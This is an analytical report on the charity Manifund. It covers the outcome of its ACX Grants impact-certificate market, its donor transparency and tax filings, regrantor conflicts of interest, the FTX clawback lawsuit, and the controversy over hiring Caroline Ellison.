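The ACX Grants market was the most ambitious round. Alexander had received 351 proposals and, by Manifund's count, funded 33 of them with ordinary grants totaling $1.35 million. About 140 of the other applicants were eligible for the market and interested, but many never finished the paperwork. Twelve projects reached their minimum funding, raising a total of about $50,000 at a combined valuation of about $200,000.

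About a third of that money probably came from people who were investing someone else's. When the market attracted little attention, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. Anton Makiievskyi, who funded this, gave one of them another $5,000 after reading his comments. Manifund was delighted with the volunteers' feedback, but some of them disliked having to look for profits, and some found the market extremely confusing. *Manifund prediction markets but charity* describes how one volunteer planned to split the $500 between five projects and began by mistakenly donating to one instead of buying its certificate.

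The market also started with weaker projects, since Alexander had already funded the obviously good ones. AI safety was a partial exception, because he was reluctant to fund it himself. He found it hard to judge and had possible conflicts of interest, so he expected more of those proposals to end up on the market. The organisers planned to screen out any that might do severe harm. This was sensible, because a certificate can't be worth less than zero, however much damage a project does.

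Five retroactive funders had expressed interest: Alexander's own next grants round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund put their combined giving at roughly $5 million to $33 million a year, but none had promised to buy anything. Alexander warned that a project might have only one or two plausible buyers, that the money could go to good new applicants instead of old certificates, and that he wouldn't buy a certificate he valued at less than half its starting price.

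Manifund's *Info for potential retroactive funders in the ACX Grants 2 Impact Market* sets out a plan for the funders to receive project reports at the end of 2024 and then make offers. In the summer of 2025, Alexander joked in *Apply For An ACX Grant (2025)* that he had forgotten about the certificates until Chen reminded him, and asked holders to request their final funding through a form. He still hadn't dealt with the certificates when he announced his 2025 grants that autumn. Manifold's prediction market *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back* was due to close once the major funds had announced their decisions, and was still open in September 2025. None of the five funders seems to have announced a purchase since.

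The founder of AI Safety Tokyo paid for the group's first year himself, then offered investors the credit for it. The work was already done, so an investor's only risk was that nobody would buy the certificate later. That year the group held 47 weekly study groups, which averaged seven people, and by the founder's count it moved at least four mid-career professionals towards AI safety work. To suggest a price, AI Safety Tokyo cited the $60,000 to $95,000 a year that Open Philanthropy paid some organisers of university groups.

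The certificate reached its minimum funding, according to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*. In a later update, AI Safety Tokyo reported that it had reached 100 people and helped organise two international conferences, and it kept going after its founder returned to the UK in late 2024. But in May 2026 the certificate's page showed no bids. The early bids had presumably gone through, and no later buyer was offering anything. The group still couldn't pay anyone to work full-time. Open Philanthropy had named the group as an example of work it might fund, but had never funded it.

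### Did certificates fail, or only these rounds?

In its review of 2023, Manifund gave its certificate programme 7 out of 10. By May 2024 it was less enthusiastic. Investors had been hard to attract, and Manifund still hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions.

Defenders of the idea can reply that nobody has tried it properly. Alexander called the 2023 market "in many ways fake", since it had one buyer, a fixed sale date and a cap on spending. Chen (2026), in *What happened to impact markets?*, grants that the small tests "didn't pan out", because skilled investors are scarce and the overhead isn't worth it for small sums. He still thinks impact markets are the best way known to coordinate philanthropy at scale, just as ordinary markets coordinate the technology industry. A commenter who had discussed the design with Alexander added that if a flawed mechanism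 fails, nobody can tell whether the idea or the set-up was at fault.

This is a fair defence of the theory, since five small rounds can't show what would happen with a hundred million dollars. But size doesn't explain what went wrong after the 2024 market. The funders had ample budgets, and only twelve projects had raised money. Someone had to read the reports and make offers, and more than a year later Alexander hadn't done so. Evaluation had already been slow and unpopular work in the Community Fund, where the final judging was a month late, and a larger market would need much more evaluation.

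The uncertainty also makes the next round harder, since investors will remember the last one. Another commenter told Chen that certificates offer little incentive unless people are sure someone will pay for good work, and suggested limiting a market to, for example, the graduates of one fellowship. Chen liked the suggestion but noted that at some point such a market becomes a prize. A funder who knows what result it wants should probably offer a prize instead, with the money set aside in advance.

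### What remains in 2025 and 2026

Manifund lists no certificate round after the 2024 market. Earlier in 2026, Chen proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference whose speakers included several early supporters, but nobody signed up. He still hopes to revive impact markets, but in the comments under *What happened to impact markets?* he wrote that Manifund's current plans were not "full steam ahead on impact markets". Manifund plans to start with demonstrations, publishing estimates in imaginary dollars of what various funders and projects have achieved. The Timaeus calculation, which uses imaginary "impact equity", is the same kind of exercise.

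Chen also suggests that founders set up ordinary companies. A small funder could buy shares early, and a large one could later pay the company a prize or invest at a higher price and let the early funder cash out. Company law already settles who owns what, so nobody would need a new financial instrument. But much of the best AI safety work happens in nonprofits, which can't sell shares. Alexander planned a similar experiment for his 2025 round. Some grants to startups would give ACX Grants a claim on future equity, and any gains would go into later rounds.

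ACX Grants has continued as an ordinary grants programme. Alexander and his evaluators choose the projects, while Manifund collects the donations, makes the payments and maintains the software. Chen also helps evaluate proposals. The payments mostly run smoothly, though in 2024 a problem with Manifund's payment processor delayed a few grants by four to five weeks.

The 2025 round drew 654 applications for its 42 awards, a success rate of about 6%. Astral Codex Ten gave the sums for 39 of them, which add up to $1.645 million, well above the $1 million Alexander had expected to give. AI safety received little of it. Four grants clearly fit:

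- $65,000 for Good Ancestors, which works on AI policy in Australia
- $30,000 to brief EU policymakers on advanced AI
- $15,000 to train language models to report their own decision processes honestly
- $5,000 to generate thousands of novels in which AI turns out well, for use as training data

Together they come to $115,000, or 7% of the published total. Adding $50,000 for a study of political bias in language models raises the share to 10%. Alexander expected the next round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027. The 2025 form took 15 to 30 minutes, so it's reasonable for an AI safety applicant to apply, but ACX Grants would be an unreliable main source of money.

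## Deciding whether to trust Manifund: donors, public records and disputes

Manifund, a small charity, handles the money for ACX Grants, regrants and public appeals, so donors have to trust it to keep good accounts and stay solvent. They also have to trust whoever picks the projects. They can check a fair amount of this themselves.

### Who supplies the money

Manifund publishes much more about who receives money than about who gives it. Most of the 2023 regranting budget came from one anonymous donor. Manifund's list of regrants names the person who picked each project, but not the donor who paid for it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a donor had a stake in a grant, or whether the programme would survive if one person stopped giving. Donors can have good reasons to stay anonymous, and US charities don't have to publish donors' names.

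A few names are public, including Anton Makiievskyi, who paid for the volunteers' stakes in the 2024 certificate market, and Jueyan Zhang, who has arranged at least $1.15 million in loans and investments through Manifund. These sums are only a small part of the $18 million total.

Much of the money for AI safety now depends on the value of AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic did so in November 2026. Stan warned that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on the companies' own valuations. Manifund seems quite exposed to a fall in those valuations, since it is recruiting self-funded regrantors among AI company employees who can now sell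 their shares. If the shares crashed, Manifund could lose these donors just as the large funders that take over funding its early projects were cutting back.

Manifund pays for its operations mainly from its 5% fee. In comments from autumn 2026, Austin Chen estimated that it held $6 million to $8 million, most of which belonged to donor accounts or to side projects such as the Frame Fellowship for video creators. Only about $400,000 was unrestricted. He thought this would last three to six months, mostly because of the cost of running the Mox workspace in San Francisco. Donors who only want to fund a researcher through the website therefore also rely on Manifund to manage the workspace's costs.

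### What outsiders can inspect

Manifund advertises that "everything" about it is public, including proposals, evaluations, finances, source code and meeting notes. In a comment on *Announcing Manifund Regrants*, Chen wrote that ideally almost all information would be public, except perhaps dangerous knowledge such as how to build bombs. Manifund told Open Philanthropy that openness makes funders easier to trust, shows applicants what funders want, and lets new grantmakers build a record.

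Some of Manifund's published material is unusually frank for a charity. The notes *Caleb Austin on Manifund processing EA Funds* discuss a possible merger with EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds, and the problem that EA Funds applicants might not want their grants made public.

The reasons for grants are less complete. Three of the five regrantors who funded Forethought have comments beside their grants in Manifund's list, but the other two, who gave $15,000 between them, don't. Lauren Mangla's $30,000 grant for a project on "acausal" interactions (cooperation between agents that can't affect each other) also has no comment. A donor who wants to follow a regrantor's judgement should read several of that person's comments first.

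According to its 2024 Form 990, the annual return that US charities file, Manifund took in $4.22 million and spent $3.41 million, 92% of it on grants. A copy is available on Siviq, a website that republishes charities' tax filings. Manifund spent about $118,000 on salaries and $132,000 on conferences, which are low running costs for a charity that makes hundreds of small payments.

Manifund said it had no written conflict-of-interest policy, no policy on keeping documents, and no financial statements that an independent accountant had audited or reviewed. Federal tax law doesn't require either policy, and a tiny charity may reasonably put them off, but by 2024 Manifund was handling millions of dollars of other people's money.

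In the return, Manifund reported $97,133 in pay for officers, directors and key employees, but it listed no employees and no pay for any of the three directors it named. Chen says he has never taken a salary from Manifund. The most likely explanation is that someone entered another person's pay on the wrong line, a mistake an auditor would probably have noticed.

Manifund's own database also had mistakes. In 2026, a new tool for reconciling its records found several wrongly recorded transactions, with five- to six-figure amounts. These errors don't mean that any money was missing, but they show that public records can be wrong for a long time without outside readers noticing. The source code shows how the website calculates a donor's balance, but nobody can use it to check that the bank account holds the money.

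### Trace

Manifund also runs Trace, a public database of AI safety grants. According to *Announcing Trace* (2026), the database covers $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants going back to 2003, from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Manifund's staff built it because they kept needing to know how much a group had raised and when.

Donors can use Trace to check what applicants say about their other funding. Before pledging to an organisation, they can look up who has funded it and ask why an earlier funder stopped. They can also compare Manifund's grants with those of Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

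Manifund warns that it guessed the totals for funders that don't report their grants, and that AI assigned most of the cause labels in Trace, which may be wrong. Some older entries come from a volunteer's website whose data nobody has fully checked. Trace isn't meant to be complete outside AI safety. A group with no grants in Trace may still have had private donors, and a long list of grants doesn't show what a group achieved with them.

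### Conflicts of interest

Manifund picks regrantors who know their field well, so they often know the people they fund, and Manifund sometimes treats this as an advantage. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* describes Evan Hubinger's grant to MATS as less exciting than his grants to people he had mentored there, who had less money and were less visible. Many funders would have someone else decide on grants to a mentor's own students. Manifund's view is reasonable, since a mentor may be the only person who knows how good an unknown researcher is, but it makes favouritism hard to rule out. In May 2026 Neel Nanda gave $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", which, judging by its name, came from his own group of MATS trainees.

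Some regrantors have also benefited from the programme. Marius Hobbhahn, who became a regrantor in 2025, runs Apollo Research, which regrantors funded in 2023. Ryan Kidd runs MATS, which Hubinger had funded. This isn't improper, but regrantors may find it awkward to turn down someone who could be judging their own application next year.

Regrantors disclose some of these ties in their comments. When Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone, she wrote that she worked at AIFP (the AI Futures Project) and that "we've been working with Lightcone on some new projects". Thomas Larsen added a "COI Note" (for conflict of interest) to his $10,000 grant to Lightcone. These notes help readers decide how much weight to give a recommendation, but the decision doesn't pass to anyone more independent. The stricter check in Manifund's rules applies to projects that regrantors advise. For looser ties, donors mostly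 have to rely on regrantors to disclose them.

Readers can easily miss a connection between a grant's recipient and the person who directed the money. *Regranting in 2026* describes Dan Hendrycks's $190,000 grant for the WMDP benchmark as going to a research project by a PhD student and an undergraduate. But Manifund's tax return lists the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs, as the recipient of a $190,000 grant for "Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AIs". The centre may have just handled the money for the two students, and the benchmark proved useful. Still, including his $250,000 for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks directed $440,000 to work connected with his own organisation.

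Austin Chen also has overlapping roles. He made 30 of the 146 regrants in the 2025 round, worth about $92,000, while running the charity that approves them. On a $10,000 grant to AI Digest, he wrote that he was excited to approve the project and contribute some funding himself. Manifund also uses Pangram, which detects AI-written text, to flag proposals and make some less visible. Chen has disclosed a personal investment of $10,000 in Pangram. These are small sums, but a second person should probably sign off when Chen is both the funder and the approver.

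It isn't obvious who that would be. In 2024 the board had three members: Chen, Vishal Maini and Ross Rheingans-Yoo. Manifund counted two of them as independent, but also reported a family or business relationship among its leaders.

### Is the community funding itself?

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), by Jacob Davis, criticizes effective altruism as a whole, arguing that the movement now mainly supports an insular subculture around the tech industry. Davis's main evidence is that Coefficient Giving devoted nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 grants to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, compared with about $150 million for global health and development. Davis thinks this fails the movement's own tests, because AI safety is no longer short of money and nobody has a convincing technical plan for achieving it. The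 funding does support many conferences, think tanks and fellowships for people inside the community.

Parts of this argument apply to Manifund, though most of it is about other subjects and Manifund appears in a photo caption about the hiring of Caroline Ellison. Joel Becker, the only donor to Lyptus's appeal, wrote that his colleagues had "extremely heavily influenced" his view of the group. Larsen backed the acausal project partly because several people he trusted in the same small field recommended it. In both cases, specialists relied on other specialists, and no outside donor added money.

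Manifund replies that this is what regranting is for, and presents the programme as a way for donors "less enmeshed in AI safety" to use the expertise and contacts of people who know the field. This is a good reply as far as finding projects goes. A medical charity also pays medical researchers and asks other researchers which of them are good, and a donor with no background in AI would struggle to judge Lyptus alone.

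It works less well for judging whether a whole line of work is worth funding. People who have built their careers on AI safety are unlikely to conclude that it has enough money, and nobody at Manifund is assigned to argue otherwise. Newcomers can at least post a proposal, as anyone can. Chen has described making a small grant to a Chinese-speaking student whose AI-written proposal initially put him off. A donor who takes Davis's criticism seriously could use Manifund to fund such people directly, and ask someone outside the community about the larger grants.

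### The FTX lawsuit

The lawsuit is a more immediate risk to donors' money. According to OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v Manifold Markets Inc* (2024), FTX and three related companies sued Manifold Markets in the Delaware bankruptcy court on November 8, 2024, to recover $508,000 in allegedly fraudulent transfers. This is a clawback, in which a bankrupt estate demands the return of money it paid out earlier. Piancey reports that the estate added Manifold for Charity to the case in July 2025 and now demands "no less than $1,508,000".

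The additional $1 million probably refers to FTX's investment in the company, not to the charity's grant. The Future Fund had offered Manifold Markets $1 million in seed money, with $250,000 at once and $750,000 if the company raised the same amount elsewhere. Manifund's share of the claim may therefore be closer to $500,000, although it is now a defendant alongside the company.

Austin Chen says the $500,000 was a grant for a programme in which successful traders on Manifold chose charities to receive donations. Manifund ran the programme for about two years and gave away most of the money. The largest amounts were about $61,000 to GiveWell, $38,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund and $27,000 to Rethink Priorities. These add up to only a quarter of the grant, so they don't show where most of it went. Chen says Manifund offered to return the unspent money, and that the case was still in litigation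 in autumn 2026.

Having spent the money on charity may be a weak legal defence. The estate filed a similar suit on the same day against Goodly Labs, a nonprofit that had received $685,000 from FTX's charitable arm. On February 27, 2026, the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware allowed the main claims against Goodly to proceed (*Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*).

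Goodly had argued that the money came from FTX's charity, which wasn't bankrupt, and not from the bankrupt companies. The judge found it plausible that the charity was merely an extension of those companies, because FTX's insiders controlled both and had funded the charity with customers' deposits. She also accepted that donations could have furthered the fraud by improving the insiders' reputations, which helped attract more investment. She dismissed a separate claim of unjust enrichment because the estate had alleged no wrongdoing by Goodly, but she allowed the estate to try again.

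At this early stage, the judge had to assume that the estate's allegations were true, and the ruling doesn't decide Manifund's case. But it suggests that Manifund might have to pay even if it acted in good faith.

Even $500,000 would be more than all of Manifund's unrestricted money, and the full $1,508,000 would be nearly four times Manifund's unrestricted money. A settlement could cost less. Chen points to Lightcone, which received about $4.2 million from the Future Fund, eventually returned about $1.7 million, or 40%, and also spent perhaps $600,000 on legal fees. At the same rate, Manifund would return about $200,000 of its grant and also pay its own legal costs.

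Chen has considered donating a large sum of his own money to help settle the case. He and his wife have about $1.6 million in savings and easily sold investments. He seemed open to returning the full $500,000 if it would persuade people to accept Ellison's role, but worried that many would still refuse to work with Manifund.

It is unclear how a judgment would affect the money in donors' accounts. Donors have legally given this money to Manifund, but much of it is reserved for particular purposes. Until the case is resolved, it seems wise to add money only when a project is ready to receive it, instead of leaving a large balance on the site.

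One of Manifund's directors, Rheingans-Yoo, has also had his own dispute with the estate. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025) reported that Rheingans-Yoo, whom Sam Bankman-Fried had recruited to help with FTX's charitable giving, wanted $650,000 of his bonus to go to Manifold for Charity. The estate's trust objected, and he accused the trust of a "vendetta". If he is still a director, one of the three people overseeing Manifund's response to the lawsuit has a personal dispute with the other side.

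### The hiring of Caroline Ellison

Ellison was sentenced to two years in prison for her part in the FTX fraud and was released in January 2026. She began a work trial at Manifund on July 13, four weeks before her full-time job started. Manifund's users did not learn that "Carol" was Ellison until September 11.

In Chen and Carol's announcement, Chen explained that he had enjoyed Ellison's writing and invited her to Manifest, a forecasting festival, to meet her. She came to his booth and asked about joining his team. He felt indebted to the FTX Future Fund, which had helped to pay for Manifold and inspired much of Manifund's work. He also believed in redemption, and noted that she had admitted her faults, helped creditors recover their money and served her sentence. Manifund also needed skilled people, and Ellison had already proved useful by building the tool that found the wrongly registered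 transactions.

Chen apologised for the pseudonym, calling it a "minor deception", but still endorsed the decision to use it. Ellison said she hadn't wanted a public announcement when she might lose the job a month later. This is a fair reason for keeping quiet during the trial, but it doesn't explain why the announcement came a month after she started full-time. Throughout this time she answered users and published research as Carol, and *Announcing Trace* gave Carol's address as the contact for new data. Chen later admitted that a pledge he had made about Ellison's blogging was "kind of a joke, and a bit of misdirection". This was a serious lapse for a charity that promotes itself as open.

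In the comments, Cate Hall said the decision showed "truly terrible judgment" and would damage other effective altruist organisations as well as Manifund. Another commenter, Electrace, pointed out that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and that building a reconciliation tool was the least one should expect of someone in the job. Electrace also asked whether Manifund had advertised the position or considered anyone else. Chen's account mentions no other candidates.

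Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), who had led Effective Ventures US through the aftermath of FTX's collapse, gave the most detailed criticism. He supports second chances but argued that trust "has to be earned, not simply extended", and that Ellison had moved far too quickly from prison to a role with influence over finance and philanthropy. CEA would not give a finance job to someone recently convicted of financial fraud, whatever the effect on its reputation.

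Another critic compared the hiring with Chen's decision to invite Richard Hanania to Manifest. Hanania is a political writer whose views on race had drawn strong objections. Chen answered that he felt "somewhat vindicated" about Hanania, who had since supported some effective altruist causes and criticised racism. Both cases suggest that Chen is willing to back his own judgement of a person when he expects many others to object. This may help him find neglected projects, but a charity whose leader works this way needs a strong board.

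Chen asks people to judge Manifund by its work, and has linked to Ellison's code and her comments on the site. These are useful, but the announcement doesn't say who can release payments or whether a second person must approve them, which donors also need to know. The reconciliation tool is a point in Ellison's favour, although an outside accountant could have found the same errors without asking donors to trust someone with a fraud conviction. Her job could also complicate the lawsuit. In the Goodly case, the estate named her as one of the insiders behind the fraud, so she might become a witness in a case against her employer.

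The clearest consequence so far is that CEA will not give Manifund a platform through its programmes, such as recruiting booths at its events, for the foreseeable future. Chen called CEA's response "entirely reasonable" and apologised for making CEA's work harder. Losing this access may make it harder for Manifund to meet donors and recruit staff. In late November 2026, Manifund's website still listed a team of two, Chen and Ellison, and its count of funded projects had kept rising since mid-September. Some donors evidently stayed, but the count doesn't show how many left or gave less.
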